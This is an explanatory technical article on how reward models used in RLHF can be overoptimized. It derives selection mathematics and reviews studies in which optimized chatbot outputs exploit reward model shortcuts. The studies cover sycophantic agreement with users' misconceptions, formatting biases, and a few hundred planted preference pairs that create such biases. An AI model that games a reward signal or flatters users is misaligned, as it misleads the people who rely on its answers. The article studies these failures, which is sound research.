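# Reading reward model shortcuts from the outputs that optimization against them produces

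## What a reward model is and what optimizing against it does

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score that stands in for human judgment of the response. Chatbot developers use reward models because people cannot grade every response that training produces. The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name describes in three stages. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher.

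The score is an approximation, and it can overvalue a response's length, its formatting or a particular phrase. Such an error may be hard to spot in any single score, but it becomes easier to spot once a policy has been optimized to score well, because its outputs then contain more of the overvalued feature. Researchers therefore work backwards from high-scoring outputs to the features that the reward model overvalues. How much they can infer depends on how the outputs were produced and on what else changed along with the suspected feature.

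### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of choices. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one; nobody writes down a number. To get from choices to numbers, RLHF borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

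P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

To build the reward model, engineers usually take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and outputs the score. Training then minimizes the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected:

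loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A pair with equal scores has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss is 0.05 when the preferred response scores three points higher and 3.05 when the rejected one does, so pairs in the wrong order have the strongest effect on the model's weights.

This loss does not depend on why the annotator preferred a response. If the preferred responses are mostly the longer ones, then scoring longer responses higher lowers the loss, whether the annotators liked the length or the extra information. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions explain the same set of preferences, however large the set is, so an irrelevant feature can look exactly like a relevant one.

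The loss also doesn't fix the zero point of the scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is a constant that can differ between prompts. Adding it to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Only differences between responses to the same prompt are therefore meaningful, and a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another can't show which response is better. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the median score of several reward models, which makes no sense if each model has its own constants, so they added a term to the loss that pulls the scores of each pair towards a sum of zero.

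A trained reward model still disagrees with people fairly often. On a dataset of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues matched the human choice in 66% to 71% of held-out pairs, depending on model size, and a much larger model reached 79.5%. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the labels, since annotators also disagree with one another.

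### Selection, search and reinforcement learning

The simplest use of the score is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. The policy's weights don't change, so this method only returns responses the policy could already have produced, but it changes how often each kind of response is returned.

Researchers can search deliberately for poor text that a reward model scores highly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* by training an adversarial policy, a language model that is rewarded when the target reward model gives a high score and a second reward model gives a low one. The policy succeeded more than 80% of the time against three strong reward models, and some of the responses it found had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. Such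 findings show that a weakness exists, but not whether ordinary training would run into it.

Ordinary training means reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from the competent language model it started as, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for distance:

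maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy π generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from the starting policy π₀. It is the average, over responses generated by π, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π₀. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

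The exact solution to this objective, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis, gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ). If one response to a prompt scores a point higher than another, then with λ at 0.5 the ratio of their probabilities shifts by a factor of e², about 7.4, in favour of the higher-scoring one. With λ at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. The constant C(x) cancels, but the size of score differences matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Two reward models can therefore put every pair of responses in the same order and still produce different policies. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows why small errors in the score matter. A response that owes its extra point to a stock phrase gains probability by the same factor as one that owes it to a correct answer. The penalty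 limits how far the policy moves but, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, does not correct the reward model's errors.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and shortcuts

The optimizer increases a score called the proxy reward, which is supposed to track a better measure of quality called the gold reward. In practice nobody can observe the gold reward directly, so researchers have to choose a substitute for it.

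Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized against the proxies, and scored the results with both the gold and proxy models. Past some point the gold score began to fall while the proxy score kept rising, which they call overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used the same design, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelling up to 300,000 pairs for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

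Overoptimization differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains. An overfit model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy reward was the wrong target.

A gold model can score any number of responses at little expense, and it gives the experimenter an exact score to check against. But it is itself a reward model, presumably with its own quirks, so the experiment measures departure from that model rather than from human judgment. Other substitutes have weaknesses too. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their optimized outputs with a larger reward model. They worried that it might make errors similar to those of the smaller ones because it had learned from the same data, so they added an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses. Bukharin and colleagues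 used human judges and two LLM judges when they attacked real reward models.

*DynaCF* (2026), a paper on training more robust reward models, describes shortcut learning as reliance on correlations that predict well in the training data but do not match the intended task. This description follows earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues on neural networks in general. For reward models, *DynaCF* lists length, formatting, markers of confidence and template-like expressions as shortcuts. A testable working definition is that a shortcut is a feature of a response that raises the reward model's score without making the response better according to a stated reference, whether human raters, a gold reward or a stronger judge. The choice of reference matters because a feature that counts as a shortcut under one reference can make the response better under another.

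Lamparth and colleagues give a stricter definition. They call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not vary with it when the prompt and all other features are held fixed. They tie the definition to a particular distribution of prompts and responses, which makes sense because numbered steps, for example, may improve a recipe a good deal but add nothing to a one-line factual answer. The researchers also concede that length may well count as relevant under their definition, since it often correlates with real information, and that preference data alone cannot separate the part of its effect that reflects information from the part that does not.

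Raters may also like some of these features. Lambert observes that average users often prefer longer, more complete answers to terse ones. Showing that a reward model gives longer answers higher scores is therefore not enough to call length a shortcut; that judgment also needs the reference as evidence.

### Why look at optimized outputs

Developers routinely test a reward model by counting its mistakes on a fixed set of human preferences. This is simpler than examining the outputs of optimization, but it covers only the responses in the set, and optimization produces others.

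Eisenstein and colleagues measured how differently reward models with similar held-out accuracy can behave. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds. They used five seeds for pretraining the language model and, for each of those, five for the later training on preferences. Accuracy on held-out pairs typically varied by less than a percentage point across the 25. But when used for best-of-n on the same 16 candidate responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot dialogue. Each model's winners also scored much lower under models from other pretraining runs. Some of the disagreement over winners may be harmless, since several of the 16 candidates can be about equally good. The gap in scores is harder to dismiss, because it means each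 model was rewarding something that the others did not reward as highly.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, groups together eight strong reward models whose accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. Policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on the downstream evaluation, and the best policy was trained against the least accurate reward model. Accuracy did not predict the result of training within this group, but eight models of similar strength are too few to conclude that accuracy is useless.

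Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a repair to a reward model removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set. The evaluator can tell the difference from the outputs of a policy trained on the repaired reward, provided that they track the other features too. Their experiment shows the kind of change a fixed set would miss. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length. The responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped, while scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty.

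### The chain of inference in outline

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reward model scores answers to gardening questions. A researcher has a policy write 16 answers to each of 500 questions and keeps the highest-scoring answer to each. When she compares these winners with ordinary answers, she notices that 40% of the winners end with an offer of further help, against 12% of the ordinary answers. This makes the closing offer a candidate shortcut, but the winners are also longer and contain more lists, so the offer may only be correlated with whatever earned the score.

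So she makes controlled edits, which change one feature and as little else as possible. She adds a closing offer to answers that lack one, deletes it from answers that have one, and scores both versions of every answer. Both versions respond to the same prompt, so the unknown constant C(x) cancels. If the versions with the offer score 0.4 points higher on average, that difference is the offer's effect on the reward. She has not yet had to judge whether the offer is any good.

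To tell whether the closing offer is a shortcut, she needs the reference, which is the raters' own preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.4 predicts that raters will prefer the version with the offer about 60% of the time. She shows raters the edited pairs. If they choose the version with the offer half the time, the reward model is rewarding something they do not value, and the offer is a shortcut relative to those raters. If they choose it 60% of the time, the reward model has learned a real preference of theirs, even if everyone else finds the offer tiresome.

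## What the mathematics of selection lets one infer

In the gardening example, closing offers rose from 12% of ordinary answers to 40% of the winners. Exact formulas connect such rates, both for best-of-n and for training with a KL penalty. They show how much an observer can infer about a reward model from the rise, and why the rise alone can't show that the offer raised the score.

### Best-of-n and the top of the ranking

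Take a single prompt and rank everything the starting policy might write in reply by its score. The quantile u of a response is the probability that a fresh response scores no higher, so a response at u = 0.9 does at least as well as 90% of what the policy writes. A random response is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses lands below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

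n · u^(n−1).

With n = 16, the winner's average quantile in the ranking is 0.94, and half of all winners come from the top 4.2%. With n = 64, half come from the top 1.1%.

Now let m(u) be the share of responses at quantile u that have some feature. The share of winners with the feature is

∫₀¹ m(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

If m(u) is the same at every quantile, selection doesn't change how common the feature is. The density never exceeds n, so best-of-16 can't make any feature more than 16 times as common. The formula also gives some idea of the shape of m(u). In the gardening example, the steepest straight line that averages 12% rises from 0% at the bottom of the ranking to 24% at the top, which would put closing offers in only 23% of winners. For that share to reach 40%, the offers must be concentrated near the top of the ranking.

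Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so any stretching of the scale that keeps the order produces the same winners.

The same density gives the KL divergence between the winners and the starting policy. The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over winners is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Researchers had often used this expression as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a policy with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at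 n = 16 is below 0.0005, so the formula is safe to use for paragraph-length answers but not for one-word answers.

### Reweighting by the reward

Under a KL penalty, the ideal trained policy is the starting policy reweighted by exp(r/λ). Write t for 1/λ, so that t = 0 is the starting policy and larger t means stronger optimization. The average of a feature f under the reweighted policy is

E_t[f] = Σ π₀ f e^(tr) / Σ π₀ e^(tr),

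where both sums run over all responses to the prompt. Differentiating with respect to t gives

dE_t[f]/dt = E_t[f·r] − E_t[f]·E_t[r] = Cov_t(f, r).

A feature spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Under light optimization, its average therefore changes by about Cov₀(f, r)/λ, where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's own responses. The identity is general. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives a version with the gold reward in place of f for a softened best-of-n, which picks among n responses at random but favours high scores.

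The covariance must be computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Suppose a reward model scores answers to recipe questions higher than answers to history questions, and recipe answers contain more lists. Pooling the answers to both would show that lists correlate with high scores, but this correlation creates no pressure towards lists, because the policy never chooses between a recipe and a history answer.

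For a binary feature with base rate p, the covariance equals p(1−p) times the gap in average reward between responses with and without it. A one-point gap gives 0.25 at a base rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%, so common features increase first, even when a rare one earns the same bonus. Under stronger optimization, a rare feature can still become nearly universal. If the scores of responses with the feature have the same distribution as the others, shifted up by one point, the reweighting multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(1/λ). At λ = 0.1, that takes the feature from 1% of responses to 99.6%. Real training may stop well short of the ideal policy, but best-of-16 could not come close to 99.6%.

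Researchers can compute the covariance before training, so they can also use it as a forecast, which later experiments tested.

### A worked example with three features

Suppose a reward model computes r = 0.8q + 0.6f, where q is a response's quality and f is its number of lists, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose also that q and f are independent and normally distributed across the starting policy's responses. The squared weights add up to 1, so r also has a standard normal distribution, and the highest of 16 draws from it averages about 1.766. Because the variables are normal, a feature's average among responses with a given score is that score times the feature's covariance with r, which here equals its weight. Best-of-16 winners therefore gain, on average, 0.8 × 1.766 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations in quality and 0.6 × 1.766 ≈ 1.06 in lists.

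Suppose a third feature g, the number of headings, has no effect on the score. Writers who use lists also tend to use headings, so g has a correlation of 0.5 with f, but it has none with q. The covariance of g with the reward is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and winners have 0.53 standard deviations more headings than ordinary answers. Training also increases headings, with shifts of 0.8/λ in q, 0.6/λ in f and 0.3/λ in g.

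Policy drift, the change in how often features appear in a policy's outputs over training, thus shows which features covary with the reward, not which ones cause it. A regression of the reward on q, f (lists) and g (headings) would recover the weights 0.8, 0.6 and 0. If lists were left out, however, the regression would give headings a weight of 0.3, with no sign of the error. Nobody has a complete inventory of a text's features, so such omissions are hard to rule out. A controlled edit can distinguish g from f, because adding headings without changing the lists would leave the score unchanged.

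Conversely, a reward model may overvalue a feature that stays level or declines under optimization. Suppose r = 0.8q + 0.3h, where h is the number of hedging phrases, and weaker answers contain more of them, so that h and q have a correlation of −0.5. Each extra hedge raises the score, but the covariance of h with the reward is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so best-of-16 winners contain fewer hedges than ordinary answers, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

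### Features too rare to select

Best-of-n selects only from responses the starting policy wrote. If a feature has a base rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 16 responses contains it is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, about 15%. For 64 responses it is about 47%. These figures are also ceilings on the feature's frequency among winners, reached if the reward model scores every response with the feature above every response without it. Over 500 prompts, best-of-16 could then yield some 74 winners with the feature where ordinary sampling would yield about 5, and a careful reader would notice. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the ceiling for best-of-16 is 0.16%, or less than one expected winner in 500 prompts, so the winners might not contain the feature even if the reward model strongly favored it.

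Training is less restricted than best-of-n selection. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical paper without new model experiments, Wahi (2026) points out that a language model normally gives every finite string some probability, so training doesn't make impossible outputs possible, but it can make extremely unlikely ones common. Reinforcement learning still has to sample a behaviour before it can reward it, but it samples from the updated policy at every step. A feature that goes from 1% to 5% of outputs in the first updates turns up five times as often in the next batch as it did at the start. A feature's absence from best-of-n winners is therefore weak evidence that longer training wouldn't produce it.

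### The curves of Gao and colleagues

In the worked example, suppose that lists are worthless and the gold reward is 0.8q. The winners' proxy reward rises by 1.77 and their gold reward by 1.13, or 64% as much. Gao and colleagues gave the general rule in 2022 for a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, where both the gold reward and the noise are normal. The gold reward's gain, as a fraction of the proxy's gain, equals the variance of the gold reward divided by the variance of the proxy. Under these assumptions, stronger selection wastes effort but does no harm, because the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy.

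Their experiments showed something worse. They plotted the gold model's score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With a gold score of zero for the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly overoptimization reduces it. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

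Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL divergence), and it accurately predicted results they collected afterward for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula's coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data improved the proxies, though proxies of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with a 6-billion-parameter policy as with a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

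The comparison of reinforcement learning with best-of-n matters more for reading outputs. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain or the same decline. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. KL divergence is therefore a poor common scale for how far two methods have pushed a reward model into its errors. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

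A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. The formula fit, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the logarithm probably has no deep meaning. The paper also found that smaller models, and models held to a tighter KL budget, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

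These curves show when quality falls in one family of experiments. They don't explain why it falls, and under the noise model above it could not fall.

### When the winners turn bad

The integral for best-of-n also applies with gold reward in place of the feature. Let m(u) now be the average gold reward of responses at quantile u of the proxy ranking. For a given n, the winners' average gold reward depends only on m(u). If m(u) rises all the way to the top, more samples always help. If it falls near the top, best-of-n with a large enough n will mostly select responses from the range where it falls.

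Khalaf and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four regimes. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) reach the same four in a different way in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They consider problems with checkable answers and analyze best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct response with the highest-scoring incorrect one. When the scores of both groups are normally distributed, the outcome depends on each group's mean and spread.

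| Regime | Small n | Large n | Scores of correct responses, compared with incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | better | better | higher mean, equal or larger spread |
| Reward hacking | better | worse | higher mean, smaller spread |
| Reward "grokking" | worse | better | lower mean, larger spread |
| Immediate decline | worse | worse | lower mean, equal or smaller spread |

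With few samples the means decide the race, and with many samples the spreads do, because the maximum of a large sample grows in proportion to the standard deviation. In the reward hacking row, Yano and colleagues estimate that the incorrect responses catch up at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. Say correct responses score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect ones have a standard deviation of 1.3, n* is about 260. At 1.4 it is about 23. A small error in the estimated spread therefore moves the danger point by a factor of ten, and the formula is a first approximation in any case.

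Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded gold reward, the average gold reward changes direction at most once as n grows. That is too strong. If m(u) = 1 + sin(log(−log u)), which stays between 0 and 2, the average rises and falls repeatedly as n increases. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker result that is consistent with this example, namely that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than m(u). The four regimes cover every case as long as m(u) turns at most once.

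Gui and colleagues also calculate that going from n to n + 1 samples changes the average gold reward by ∫ uⁿ(1−u) dm(u). The weight uⁿ(1−u) is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the effect of the 17th sample depends mostly on the slope of m(u) around the 94th percentile, and that of the 1,000th on the slope around the 99.9th. Accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs averages over the whole range, so a reward model can score well on it and still be wrong about the outputs it scores highest.

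Why would m(u) bend down there? Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward has a maximum. A very high score can come from a very good response or from a very large error. Gui and colleagues show that the answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare:

- With normal errors, huge errors are so improbable that a higher score always points to a better response. Winners approach the best quality available.
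- With Laplace errors, whose probability falls off at a constant exponential rate, the evidence from a higher score stops accumulating. Quality levels off above the starting average.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those of a Student t distribution, an extreme score is nearly always a fluke. Quality rises at first and then sinks back to the average of the starting policy.

The strength of the correlation between proxy and gold reward affects the n at which the downturn occurs, but not whether it occurs. All of this assumes that errors are equally large for good and bad responses. If they are largest for bad responses, even normally distributed errors can make the selected responses worse than a randomly drawn one. In one such simulation, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

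### Evidence on real reward models

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. In the three datasets for which they report score statistics, correct responses had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, and incorrect responses had the larger variance in 16. When checked problem by problem, the reward hacking condition held in 71% of cases.

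The condition only describes what happens in the limit. For the four reward models with full results by sample size, accuracy averaged over all problems kept rising up to 8,192 samples. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192, but its accuracy fell from 16% to 5% on the problems that Yano and colleagues class as hacking cases. Overall averages can therefore hide severe failures on particular problems, and most problems don't reach the failure within any ordinary number of samples.

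Gui and colleagues looked for the downturn directly by estimating m(u) near the top of the ranking. They used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. In six of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than the average response. All six involved the programming task. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. Three others reduced correctness from the second sample onwards, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points at n = 32.

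They then checked whether this estimate could guide a decision. They used half of the data to estimate the quality of the top scorers and, where it was below average, to choose a cap on n. They measured the benefit on the other half. In the six failing combinations, the cap gained 9.2 points over always using 32 samples. But pairwise accuracy was about as good as the new measure at predicting where a cap would help, and with only six failures it is hard to tell which predicts better.

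A second experiment shows how easily a test can create the failure it is meant to detect. A reward model from the Tulu 3 family scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems without seeing the questions. Correctness peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at n = 256. When Gui and colleagues masked the question but kept the usual chat format, the drop shrank to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The change of format in the first run had probably contributed to the larger drop, and a researcher studying only that run's winners could easily have blamed the hidden question instead.

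The size of the pool limits all such audits, by the same arithmetic that applies to rare features. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores can affect at most 3% of winners at n = 32 but up to 63% at n = 1,000, so passing the test with 32 responses per prompt doesn't guarantee passing it at larger n. Failing the test also doesn't identify a shortcut. Gui and colleagues describe the features of the high-scoring wrong programs, but say that these descriptions don't establish what caused the scores.

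## Best-of-n experiments: what the top-scoring responses contain

A best-of-n experiment counts how often a feature appears in ordinary responses, where n = 1, and then in the top-scoring responses as n grows. Researchers have done this for flattery, formatting and a single word. The counts are easier to collect than to explain because, by the covariance argument, a feature can become more common without itself raising the score.

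### Sycophancy and the Claude 2 preference model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied chatbots that seek the user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a mistaken claim. They began with the human choices that reward models learn from. From the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, they took 15,000 pairs of responses. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They coded each comparison as −1, 0 or +1 and fitted a logistic regression:

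P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φᵢ is the comparison on feature i and αᵢ is its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score replaced by a weighted sum of named features, so the weights are on the same scale as differences in reward. The regression matched the human choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, had reached about 72%.

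Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors in every variant of the analysis, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 0.24. The analysis controlled only for the other features on the list, as GPT-4 judged them.

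To see what selection does, Sharma and colleagues used the preference model from the training of Claude 2, which had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. For each prompt they sampled 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and let the preference model pick the best of n, for n from 1 to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

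- Feedback sycophancy is how much more positive the comments on an argument become when the user claims to like it rather than dislike it.
- Answer sycophancy is how far the accuracy of factual answers shifts when the user suggests an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy is how often the response repeats a user's wrong attribution of a poem without naming the real poet.

As n grew, selecting responses with the preference model mildly reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy relative to ordinary responses. For a stricter comparison, Sharma and colleagues gave the same preference model each dialogue with an extra opening exchange, in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant agrees. With this prefix, it consistently selected less sycophantic responses. The candidates came from the same policy, so less sycophantic responses were available, but the original scores did not rank them highest.

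The same preference model had a different effect in reinforcement learning. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose over the course of Claude 2's training, whereas mimicry had fallen under best-of-n. These results don't contradict each other, because a feature's covariance with the reward depends on the policy and the prompts, and the two experiments started from different policies and used different prompts. But nobody could have predicted the training result from the top-scoring best-of-n responses. Sycophancy was also present when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training had contributed to it.

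A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The user states one and asks for a comment, and the policy, this time prompted to be sycophantic, writes 4,096 responses. Selecting responses with the preference model again reduced sycophancy overall. On the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the selected responses still went along with the user, compared with about 25% for an oracle that always prefers a truthful response. The oracle can fail only when no candidate corrects the user, so presumably no candidate was truthful for about a quarter of these misconceptions, and for about half the preference model ranked a sycophantic response above a truthful one.

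Sharma and colleagues also compared sycophantic responses directly with corrections, using the best of 4,096 sycophantic responses. The preference model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without fact-checking tools also became less reliable as the misconceptions grew harder. Convincing agreement is therefore clearly a shortcut when judged against the facts, although the model's preference for it is partly an accurate reflection of what these raters preferred.

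### Lists, bold text and a few hundred planted pairs

Formatting is easier to count than flattery because a short program can detect a list or a bold phrase. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". In a dataset of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer responses with bold text and lists, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

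They then took 200 responses containing each pattern, removed the pattern, and had reward models and LLM judges compare the two versions. An unbiased scorer would choose the original about half the time. FsfairX, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, chose it 95.5% of the time for bold text, 68.5% for lists and 15% for emojis. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, was neutral on lists at 50.5% but chose the bold version 98% of the time. A third model, retrained from FsfairX to reduce other biases, chose the list version 84% of the time, more often than FsfairX did. Format bias thus varies a good deal between reward models, and removing one kind of bias doesn't remove the rest.

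Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to create such a bias. They deleted every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset of at most 71,600 pairs, then added pairs in which the preferred response had one of these formats and the rejected response was the same text without it. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the resulting reward model scored the formatted version higher.

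| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

At 0.70%, the additions total at most about 500 pairs. About a hundred were enough to shift lists by 20 points. So few may suffice partly because the two responses in each added pair differ only in format. The loss on such a pair can fall only if the score depends on format, whereas many other differences could explain the choice in an ordinary pair.

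The best-of-n experiment used four of these reward models, three of them trained with planted pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used a lot of formatting, wrote the candidates for 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions, and 2,000 from the preference dataset. With the reward model that had learned both biases, the share of winners with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These gains are modest for a reward model that picked the formatted version in at least 80% of the edited pairs. A win rate shows the direction of a bias but not its size, because a bonus of a tenth of a point is enough to decide nearly every comparison between otherwise identical texts but seldom determines which of 16 different answers scores highest.

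The share of lists also rose under the reward model that had seen no lists in training, although that model was almost neutral between edited versions (51.0%). Lists presumably accompanied something else that it scored highly, such as fuller answers. Someone who looked only at its top-scoring responses would have wrongly attributed their high scores to the lists.

### A word that accompanied better answers

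In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created that kind of confusion on purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on two kinds of response. One kind was accurate and safe and kept mentioning "AI", whatever the subject. The other was unhelpful or harmful and never mentioned it. They trained the model to mix the two about evenly when the prompt contained "can you", which one prompt in five did.

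GPT-4.1 ranked four of the policy's responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Hahm and colleagues used the best and worst as a preference pair. Only the preferred response contained "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.12%. When human raters judged responses to 993 prompts, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 was not favoring the word itself, since it chose the version without "AI" in 79.4% of cases when shown pairs with similar content, one with the word and one without.

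The reward model trained on these rankings did the opposite. On 1,000 new prompts, again with pairs of similar content, it gave the "AI" versions a mean reward of 5.84 and the others 5.23, and it scored the "AI" version higher 76.9% of the time. The word was therefore a shortcut relative to the judge that supplied the labels. When this reward model selected from the policy's responses to 500 prompts, the share of winners containing "AI" rose from 20% at n = 1 to 60% at n = 16. The winners' quality, which GPT-4.1 judged against the original policy, also rose.

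In a variant without the trigger phrase, about half of all responses mentioned "AI" regardless of the prompt. The next table compares the results with the ceiling from the earlier section, calculated as if the base rate were the same for all prompts.

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners with "AI" | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Ceiling | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | nearly 100% |

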